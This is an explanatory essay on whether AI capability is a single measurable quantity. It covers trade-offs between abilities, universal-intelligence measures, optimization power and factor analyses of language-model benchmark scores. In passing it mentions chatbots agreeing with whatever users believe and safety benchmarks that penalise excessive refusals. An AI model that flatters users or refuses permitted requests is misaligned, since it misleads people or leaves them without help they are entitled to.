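# Is the power of an AI system one measurable quantity or several abilities that trade off?

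## What does it mean to say that one AI system is more powerful than another?

In comparisons of AI systems, power means what a system can do: the code it can write, the questions it can answer, and the tasks it can finish without help. Writers on AI also use the word for political influence and for a system's tendency to gather control for itself, but neither sense is relevant here.

Capability, the more technical word for power, means how well a system performs some range of tasks under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a system that fails with one minute and no tools may succeed with an hour and a web browser. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has the capability to do something if it would succeed when it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes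 competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion. A badly worded test can miss a skill that a model has, so a test score is only evidence of a system's power.

Most of the systems that people compare in this way are built on a language model, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn input text into a likely continuation. Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they adjust the numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing and code. Then, in reinforcement learning, they give the model tasks and reward the outputs that score well, such as a program that passes its tests. Researchers can compare many models by giving them the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

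A benchmark gives each system a score, so any two systems can be compared on it. Whether power as a whole can also be measured by a single number depends on how many abilities a system needs and how those abilities correlate across systems.

### Four abilities

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it can do, and how predictable and limited its failures are. A pharmacist who almost always fills the same prescription correctly is reliable, and more so if the rare mistake is a late delivery and never the wrong drug.

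Speed is how much time a system needs to complete a task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out a way to compare AI with human cognition, argues that most users will get far more out of a system that fixes a coding bug in a minute than one that takes six hours, even if both fix it correctly. The paper treats speed separately from its list of cognitive abilities, partly because speed depends on hardware and network connections as well as on how a system approaches a problem.

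Breadth is the range of subjects and kinds of task a system handles. A family doctor has more of it than a hand surgeon. Novelty is the ability to produce correct or useful results that are not in the training data or the literature. A cook shows novelty by inventing a dish that customers order again, but not by following existing recipes perfectly. The result has to be good as well as new, because anyone can make a new dish by mixing ingredients at random.

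*Where AI Provides Value*, a June 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, divides abilities differently, into speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Scale is doing a job in millions of places at once, scope is roughly breadth, and sophistication is the number of interacting factors a system can take into account. The list has no separate entry for novelty. Schneier and Sanders observe that the four dimensions sometimes conflict. Widening scope often reduces accuracy, and when computing power is fixed, gaining sophistication generally means giving up some scale, which is a trade-off between abilities. No list of abilities has a claim to be the only correct one, but any list with more than one entry raises the same problem about ranking systems.

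### Complete and partial orderings

An ordering is complete if it ranks every pair of items, allowing for ties, as height does for people. A partial ordering may leave some pairs unranked. For a tenant who cares only about size and rent, a flat that is both larger and cheaper than another is better. But a large, expensive flat and a small, cheap one are unranked until the tenant decides how much an extra square metre is worth.

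AI systems with several abilities are in the position of the flats. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. In symbols, if system A has abilities a₁ to a₄ and system B has b₁ to b₄, then A dominates B when aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i and aᵢ > bᵢ for some i. Dominance is a partial ordering. Here are three invented models, with scores out of 100:

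| | Reliability | Speed | Breadth | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Model C | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Model A scores higher than model B on reliability and speed but lower on breadth and novelty. The usual way to rank them overall is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. With equal weights, A gets 65 and B gets 67.5. An insurer that wants to process claims might put a weight of 0.4 on reliability and 0.2 on each of the others, and then A leads by 70 to 68. A research laboratory using the same scores might put 0.5 on novelty, 0.3 on breadth and 0.1 on each of the others, and then B leads by 67 to 52. With these scores, A ranks higher exactly when 20 times the combined weight of reliability and speed exceeds 30 times the weight of breadth plus 20 times the weight of novelty.

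Both A and B dominate Model C, so C comes last under any set of positive weights. It is therefore clear what it means to call A more powerful than C. Calling A more powerful than B has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the work.

When several abilities are combined into one score, the ranking can depend on how each is scored. In the decathlon, athletes compete in ten events, and a scoring table converts each time or distance into points. At the 1932 Olympics, officials used a table from 1912, and Jim Bausch of the United States won gold ahead of Akilles Järvinen of Finland. Under the 1985 table, the same performances would have put Järvinen ahead.

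If the four abilities were unrelated and ties never happened, A would lead B on all four with a chance of one in sixteen, and B would lead A with the same chance, so dominance would settle one comparison in eight without any weights. If the abilities tend to rise together, dominance settles many more. In the extreme case it settles all of them, and the partial ordering becomes complete in practice. Whether power is one quantity is therefore partly an empirical question, but the phrase "one quantity" also becomes ambiguous here, because four separate abilities can still produce a single ranking.

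### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who says that power is one quantity could be making a claim about correlation, about causes or about substitution.

The correlation claim is that a model with a high score on one test tends to have high scores on others. If so, a single number will predict a good deal about a model's scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model one capability number and finds that these numbers predict benchmark scores well. This sort of pattern leads statisticians to speak of a general factor. The same paper acknowledges that one model might be better than another at coding but worse at multimodal understanding, meaning work that combines text with images or other media.

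The stronger, common-cause claim is that one underlying property makes all the scores rise. If such a property exists, a developer who increases it should see every score improve, which a correlation alone would not imply.

The substitution claim is that a surplus of one ability can make up for a lack of another. Anyone who adds up weighted scores assumes this. Under equal weights, model A's extra 20 points of reliability exactly cancel its missing 20 points of novelty. But in many jobs, a surplus of one ability can't make up for a lack of another. A buyer who needs a reliability of at least 85 will reject model B however broad it is. A buyer whose project is only as good as its weakest part will compare the models' lowest scores and choose B, with 60, over A, with 40.

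Decathletes show how the correlation claim can be true while the other two are false. Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade-offs and individual quality in decathletes*, collected personal bests in all ten events for 611 American college athletes. All 45 pairs of events were positively correlated, from 0.2 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The weakest correlations mostly involved the 1,500 metres, the one long run. *The Influence of the ACTN3 R577X Genotype on Performance*, a pilot study of Brazilian decathletes, found a correlation of 0.463 between speed over 100 metres and speed over 1,500 metres. Physiologists had expected a trade-off between the two, since sprinting favours fast muscle fibres that tire easily and distance running favours slow ones that do not. In both groups, it makes sense to call some athletes better than others.

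Good athletes need not have more of a single athletic quality. Walker and Caddigan describe a simulation of ten performances in which one bodily trait affected the first five and another affected the remaining five. A third factor, representing outside influences such as training, had a small effect on only six of the ten. Nothing affected all ten. Yet principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the single axis along which data vary most, showed all ten performances lined up in the same direction on that axis. An analyst who did not know how the data were generated would have reported a single global factor.

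Two performances can be positively correlated even when a trait that helps one harms the other. In the kind of model Walker and Caddigan use, the correlation between two performances is the sum of one term for each cause they share. In one of their examples, a bodily trait helps one performance and harms the other, each with strength 0.4, and so contributes −0.16. General quality helps both and contributes 0.49. The total is 0.33, and someone who saw only the total would suppose that the two performances don't conflict. But raising the bodily trait by half a unit, with general quality unchanged, improves one performance by 0.2 and worsens the other by 0.2.

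Researchers disagree about how large such conflicts are in real athletes. When Walker and Caddigan statistically removed general quality from their data, most of the remaining correlations were below 0.1. They estimated that changing an athlete's body to take 42.7 seconds off the 1,500 metres would add only 0.064 seconds to the 100 metres. They warn against treating even this small effect as proof of a trade-off, because the adjustment may remove part of what makes an athlete good along with the effects of training. By contrast, *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'* examined 1,369 elite competitors in 6,418 competitions and found strong trade-offs between throwing, jumping and running, after controlling for age, experience and wind.

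Part of the disagreement may come from who is in the sample. If a study admits only athletes with a high total score, anyone in it who is weak at throwing must be strong at something else. Walker and Caddigan point out that keeping only the top performers guarantees a negative correlation even where no trade-off exists. Controlling for age and wind does not by itself correct for this selection, so the elite figures probably overstate the trade-off, though it is hard to say by how much. A comparison of only the few best AI models could overstate trade-offs for the same reason.

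In the decathlon, strength in one event can substitute for weakness in another, since points from the shot put count for as much as points from the 1,500 metres. But that equivalence comes from the rulebook. A coach who needs a fourth runner for a relay can't use someone's extra ability in the shot put. Even in the decathlon, relying on one very strong event may be a poor way to win. In *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon*, Kenny, Sprevak and colleagues (2012) disputed an earlier analysis of 600 world-ranked decathletes, which had found that athletes with a stronger best event tended to perform worse overall. From the results of 92 Olympic decathletes, they concluded that success takes uniformly high performance across the events.

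### Who needs the answer

Forecasters of AI progress need a quantity to predict. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that AI capability has no such scale.

People who want to limit AI development also need a way to measure power. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for laboratories to agree on limits to how smart AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026,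 *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Limiting a single metric restrains dangerous abilities only if those abilities change along with it.

The answer also matters to anyone who compares a model with human experts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, on which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Those results are from 2025 or earlier and are weak evidence about current models, but both were correct when researchers obtained them, and a headline writer could have used either to say who was ahead.

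## Could one scale rank every intelligent system in principle?

Models A and B in the earlier example could not be ranked overall until someone chose weights for the four abilities. A scale for every intelligent system would need weights that do not depend on what a particular buyer wants. Some theorists have proposed mathematical scales. One adds up a system's success over all possible tasks, and another measures how unlikely its results would be by chance. These quantities are called "intelligence" and "optimization power", but both are close to power in the sense of what a system can get done.

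### A weighted sum over every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this definition into an equation. An agent is anything that takes actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and it gets a dollar for each correct guess. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent would notice the pattern after a few rounds and change its guess. A chess match or a week of office work can take the same form, as long as doing it well earns reward.

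The equation for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and μ is a single environment. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that gives a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score. A program's length depends on its language, so the definition must also specify a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs.

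Legg and Hutter can't give every environment the same weight, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people expect 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the heavily weighted environments.

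This scale ranks some familiar systems sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, also scores low because it can act in only one environment. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected reward, ranks highest. Legg and Hutter are less sure where people rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind people.

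The score is meant to cover everything and rewards breadth heavily, but it leaves out how long an agent takes to compute its next action, since agent and environment take turns. Legg and Hutter defend this choice by arguing that if a rat had human-level problem-solving ability, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They regard intelligence per unit of computing resources as important but separate.

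The score also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes a practical test hard to build. By itself, this doesn't rule out the scale in principle, since a quantity can be well defined and still hard to measure. The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem.

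### What the reference machine decides

Switching to another reference machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. But a ten-bit change alters an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024, and much smaller changes can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.1 in a card game, while another earns 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game. If the maze takes 10 bits to describe and the card game 12, the maze has four times the weight, and the first agent's combined score is almost three times the second's. On a machine where the maze takes 12 bits and the card game 10, the second agent ranks higher.

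Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that agents' relative intelligence could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed how large the effect could be if the machine didn't have to be simple. It used a slightly different version of the score, in which later rewards count for less.

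One of their proofs takes AIXI, as designed for some reference machine, and constructs an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then choose a new reference machine that puts almost all the weight, say 99.9%, on this environment. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that a suitable reference machine can bring the score of any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, as close to the maximum as desired.

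Dominance needs no weights, and in the earlier example it put Model C below both A and B. However, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. For any two agents, there is a situation in which they would act differently. Some environment leads to that situation, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and gives the second agent nothing. Another environment rewards the second agent's choice instead, so each agent does better than the other in at least one environment.

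These proofs rely on strange environments and machines, and Leike and Hutter say that two of the machines they use should count as unnatural. The proofs therefore leave open whether a sensible machine would rank a do-nothing agent near the top, but they show that the scale is incomplete until someone says what makes a machine sensible. Nobody has found a satisfactory rule. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring the chosen machine to be easy to simulate on a standard one doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

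Even with a natural machine, simplicity might be the wrong basis for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's focus on performance across many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable, because Occam's razor is a rule for guessing what is true and gives little guidance on which tasks are worth doing. If a hospital takes a thousand more bits to describe than a coin game, it gets 2^(−1000) times the coin game's weight, so an agent could improve enormously at medicine and its score would barely change.

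### Counting bits of optimization

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed judging a system by its results, measuring how small a target it hits given what it is trying to achieve. The calculation needs a list of possible outcomes, a weight for each, and the system's order of preference among them. Outcomes that the system ranks at least as high as the one it achieved make up some share of the total weight, and that share is the chance that a random choice would do as well. The system's optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share. Each additional bit means that the target was half as large.

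Suppose a courier who prefers shorter routes starts at a depot, makes ten stops and returns. The stops can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Only two of these orders give the shortest route, because it is equally short driven backwards. A random choice would find it once in 1,814,400 tries on average, so a program that finds it has exerted about 20.8 bits of optimization power. A program whose route only just makes the best 1% has exerted about 6.6 bits.

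Bits provide a common unit, but the number depends on choices outside the system. If the courier cares more about delivering frozen food early, the same route might be no better than a million others, and its score drops to 1.9 bits. The baseline matters too, since no real courier picks an order at random. If couriers' ordinary habits lead to the shortest route one time in 50, finding it is worth only 5.6 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, makes the baseline explicit as a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. The score also rises with the size of the problem. With twelve stops, the shortest route is worth 27.8 bits, although a program might find it almost as easily.

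Readers of the original post objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a system needs. A program that checks all 3,628,800 orders gets the same score as one that goes straight to the best. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits in a single domain. A ranking by that definition would have to penalize effort and combine results from different domains. Adding up the bits would treat 20 bits of route planning as equal to 20 bits of drug design, which is itself a choice of weights.

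In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky asked economists how they would measure intelligence across domains. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a production function, which relates a system's output on a particular task to its inputs and features. This handles effort well, since the inputs can include time and computing power. But each function covers only one task, which leaves open how to combine tasks into a single measure.

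### The argument from arbitrary weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that the problem has no solution. Their target is the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings have at least a rough place on one scale and AI climbs it from narrow skill through human level to superintelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments.
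2. A system can have a high capacity for some goals and environments and a low capacity for others.
3. To give it a single score, someone must divide goals and environments into types and weigh the types against each other.
4. No way of dividing and weighing them is uniquely correct.
5. Any single score is therefore partly arbitrary.

Legg and Hutter would accept something close to the first two steps, but they use their equation to try to deny the fourth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel support the fourth by imagining a complete scoring system, Model X, perhaps with a rule that punishes serious incompetence at important tasks. Model X gives some AI system an intelligence of 3.56. They claim that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

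Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single general capacity underlies all the separate skills. If one did, it might have settled which model was right. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes complex processing, but it is not obvious that it uses the same faculty as solving verbal puzzles. They also reject using IQ tests on machines. Language models can already beat the human average on these tests, and even if scores correlate with broader abilities in people, they need not do so in a system built differently.

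Part of their case comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider, whose *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) describes chatbots as "savant systems", far better than people in some respects and seriously deficient in others. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they make up facts and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes. Schneider calls a system "strict AGI" if its behaviour matches a normal human's across cognitive tasks. AI could reach superintelligence without passing through this stage, because developers who fix a chatbot's weaknesses have no reason to remove its superhuman strengths.

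Schneider's point is compatible with a single scale, because a system with both superhuman and subhuman skills could still be at human level overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that if the scale were real, any system on its way to superintelligence would have to pass human level at some point. They compare this to climbing a mountain, where every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but not all by the same path. They add to Schneider's point the claim that this mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

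Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to people. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, can recognise objects under a huge range of conditions but fail on an image altered in ways no human would notice. On a linear model, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle would suggest that the whole system was far below human level. They say it shows only a blind spot, like those that optical illusions reveal in people. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one kind of task is weak evidence of ability on others. Examples of AI weakness date quickly, but the argument holds as long as some unevenness remains.

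The fourth step is convincing about exact numbers, since nobody could defend 3.56 against 3.61. The further claim that a plausible rival will always give a very different result has less support. Leike and Hutter could reverse rankings because they allowed environments designed to defeat a particular agent, but a reasonable Model Y would exclude those. Reasonable models might disagree about how to rank A and B but still all place C last.

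The writer Kevin Kelly drew a stronger conclusion from the same premise, arguing that because intelligence has more than one dimension, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on CITP's technology policy blog at Princeton, argues that Kelly's case against superhuman AI is unconvincing. Kelly's inference fails because a system that beat people at every task they cared about would be smarter than humans however those tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that such a system is much less likely than one with uneven abilities.

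### When the choice of weights hardly matters

One reply is that the weights are arbitrary but the choice matters little. If systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything, different weights will produce nearly the same ranking. Samuel Wilks showed in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* (1938) that, under common conditions, almost any two weighted totals of the same scores are highly correlated.

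The insurer and the research laboratory from the earlier example show how this works. Keep their weights, and suppose that scores on each ability follow a bell curve with the same spread and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation. The agreement between the two buyers can then be calculated:

| Correlation between abilities | Correlation between the buyers' totals | Pairs of systems they rank in opposite orders |
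|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 7% |

Even when abilities are unrelated, the buyers agree on about three pairs in four, because both give some weight to every ability. When the correlation between abilities is 0.8, they agree on about thirteen pairs in fourteen. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, so their case against the scale is weaker where the correlations are strong.

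But under this reply, the scale no longer covers every possible system. The correlations come from a particular group, such as language models released in the past few years, and may not hold in one that includes chess computers and octopuses. They could also change if developers trained models differently. The remaining disagreements will mostly involve systems with similar totals, which are often the ones a buyer is choosing between. The calculation also covers only buyers who add up weighted scores, not those with a minimum requirement.

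### When chosen weights are still useful

Another reply is that many useful measures have weights that people chose. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the goods and services that a country produces, weighted by their prices. It leaves out unpaid housework, and the choice of prices can change a ranking. The United States has a larger economy than China at market exchange rates, but China's is larger after adjusting for what money buys in each country. Economists still use GDP to identify recessions, and no reasonable adjustment would make Iceland's economy larger than Germany's.

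An equivalent for AI might weight each task by what people earn for doing it. The score would be useful to anyone interested in the economic effects of AI, and its weights would be better justified than ones someone made up. But it would measure a system's value in a particular economy. If wages for translation fell because machines had become good at it, translation would count for less, and a model that translated well could drop in the ranking without having changed. Anyone who defends a composite this way accepts Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main point, that the weights come from the people using the measure.

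Some arguments about AI hold even if no single scale can rank every intelligent system. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls the objection a quibble, comparable to dismissing the idea of machines larger than humans because "largeness" is ill-defined. A crane is larger than a person by height, weight or volume. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that intelligence is not a single number but argues that humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees, and that AI could be as far ahead of humans.

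Ranking humans above chimpanzees depends on which tasks count, though not on their exact weights. Chimpanzees are better at climbing trees, but humans went to the moon, and the gap looks overwhelming because people care much more about the kinds of things humans do well. A warning about machines that surpass people at those things can reasonably use the same tasks as its measure. The comparison is much less useful for ranking two systems that each lead on half of those tasks.

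## Do benchmark scores point to a single underlying ability?

If systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others, most ways of weighting the tasks lead to similar rankings. In the thousands of benchmark scores published for language models, models that score high on one test usually score high on the rest. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence lay behind it. They still disagree about whether the pattern has one cause, and researchers now have a similar disagreement about AI.

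### How a general factor emerges from a table

An analyst begins with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each test. The analyst first rescales every column so that its average is 0 and its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 1. Otherwise, tests with a wide spread would dominate the result. The analyst then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns.

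In principal component analysis, the next step is to find the weighted total of the columns that varies most across models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise doubling the weights would increase the variance. With three tests that all correlate at 0.8, the best weights are equal, at about 0.58 each, and the weighted total has a variance of 2.6. The variances of the three columns add up to 3, so this first component accounts for 87% of the total variance. The second component is the weighted total that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

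If there are p tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is:

(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

Even if p tests are uncorrelated (r = 0), the first component accounts for 1/p of the variance, or 25% for four tests, and chance correlations in a small sample raise that share. Analysts therefore use parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components that are larger than those from the random tables.

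Factor analysis separates what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each. With one factor, the equation for a model's score on a test is:

score = loading × factor + error

The factor is an unobserved number for each model, and the loading is how strongly the test depends on it. A loading of 0.8 means the factor explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance on that test. The error covers everything peculiar to the test, such as confusing instructions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis doesn't model this error separately, so a component that looks like an ability can partly reflect the quirks of a single test.

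With several factors, each test has a loading on each of them. The analyst can rotate the factors, redrawing the axes so that each test depends mainly on one factor. Rotation changes the loadings and each factor's share of the variance, but the factors together fit the data exactly as well as before. The same table can therefore yield one large factor and two small ones, or three medium-sized factors that correlate with each other.

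### The equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

These methods are easiest to use when every model has taken every test, which is rare. New benchmarks replace old ones within a few years, and few people go back to run old models on new tests. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can compare test-takers who answered different questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a version of it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the equation:

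score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has a predicted score of 50%.

The paper anchors its scale to WinoGrande, a test of filling gaps in sentences, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is σ(1.77), or 85%. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has an estimated capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 4, GPT-4o would score 15% and GPT-5 would score 86%. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 8 percentage points on WinoGrande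 and 71 on the harder benchmark.

A computer estimates C, D and α from the scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all to reduce the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common still get comparable capability estimates, as long as other models connect the benchmarks they took.

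The ECI can't show how many abilities there are, because its equation gives each model only one capability. The paper describes this as a simplification. The equation's fit to the scores is better evidence. It explained an average of 81% of the variance between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. The capabilities were estimated from these same scores, so predictions for a new benchmark would probably be worse.

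The errors also follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch now publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics alongside the general one. The fit does not establish whether one unit on the scale always means the same amount of improvement.

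### How many factors researchers have found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports the first factor analysis of language models. The analysis found three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports one strong general factor in a much larger sample. That factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of people.

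These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' three factors had correlations of 0.22 to 0.51, which are compatible with a general ability underlying all three. Their sample was also small for so many tasks, and their three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four separate abilities under the general one, including reasoning and specialist knowledge, but the data did not support that structure. A single general factor did not fit well either, and the model they accepted added a weaker second factor for knowledge and reading.

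*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using individual answers from more than 4,000 models. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted held-out answers. Unrelated factors, one per benchmark, predicted them almost as well but were the worst at reproducing the correlations between questions.

Studies of more recent models also find a dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and parallel analysis supported only one factor in each. The two studies share a source and several benchmarks, so they are not fully independent. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that the dominant dimension explains an even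 larger share of the variance in five well-known tests. The lowest recent share comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a component analysis of the data behind the ECI.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |
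| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Every benchmark that Epoch lists for its first component has a positive weight, and the weights are fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30. The second component is only borderline significant. It gives high weights to tests of operating a computer and doing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

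Simple correlations show a similar pattern. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks from the same category rank about one in five pairs of models in opposite orders, and two from different categories about one in four. A coding benchmark therefore predicts a model's mathematics score almost as well as it predicts its score on another coding benchmark. However, some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

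Zhu also tested how much a single number leaves out. Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitated paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than expected by chance. It disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall.

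### Why the shares differ

The choice of tests matters because similar tests produce a stronger general factor. Three of the twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac used covered knowledge of subjects such as ethics and health, and they correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so the analysis in effect counted one test three times. None of the twelve measured spatial ability, which is standard in human intelligence testing. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated their result.

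Different sets of tests can produce different general factors, or none. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested the creativity of 83 models in six domains and found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in scores. This factor remained after controlling for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Someone who used only these tests would therefore have found a strong "general" factor that was partly specific to creative work.

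By contrast, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance. Three factors fitted the data best, and one of them was strictness in refusing requests. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a benchmark that penalises excessive refusals. Safety benchmarks partly measure how a developer wants a model to behave, so there is less reason to expect their scores to rise together.

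Benchmark totals can also hide differences between questions. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyzed 858 individual questions from six benchmarks with a method designed for incomplete data. It found several factors, including quantitative reasoning, common sense about everyday procedures and resistance to popular misconceptions. The data did not support a clear ranking of the leading models on these abilities.

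The range of release dates also has a large effect on how strongly benchmark scores correlate. In a group that includes both toddlers and adults, people with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. The connection mostly disappears among thirty-year-olds. Epoch cites a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) through Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

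Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove this effect by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. In Krakauer's data, the first component fell from 90% to 77% of the variance. In Zhu's, the first factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variance the tests shared, though the sample was too small to confirm a drop. A large general factor therefore seems to remain among models of the same age. As Zhu notes, the adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models have better data and training methods. The adjusted figure is therefore more relevant to choosing among current models than to forecasting future ones.

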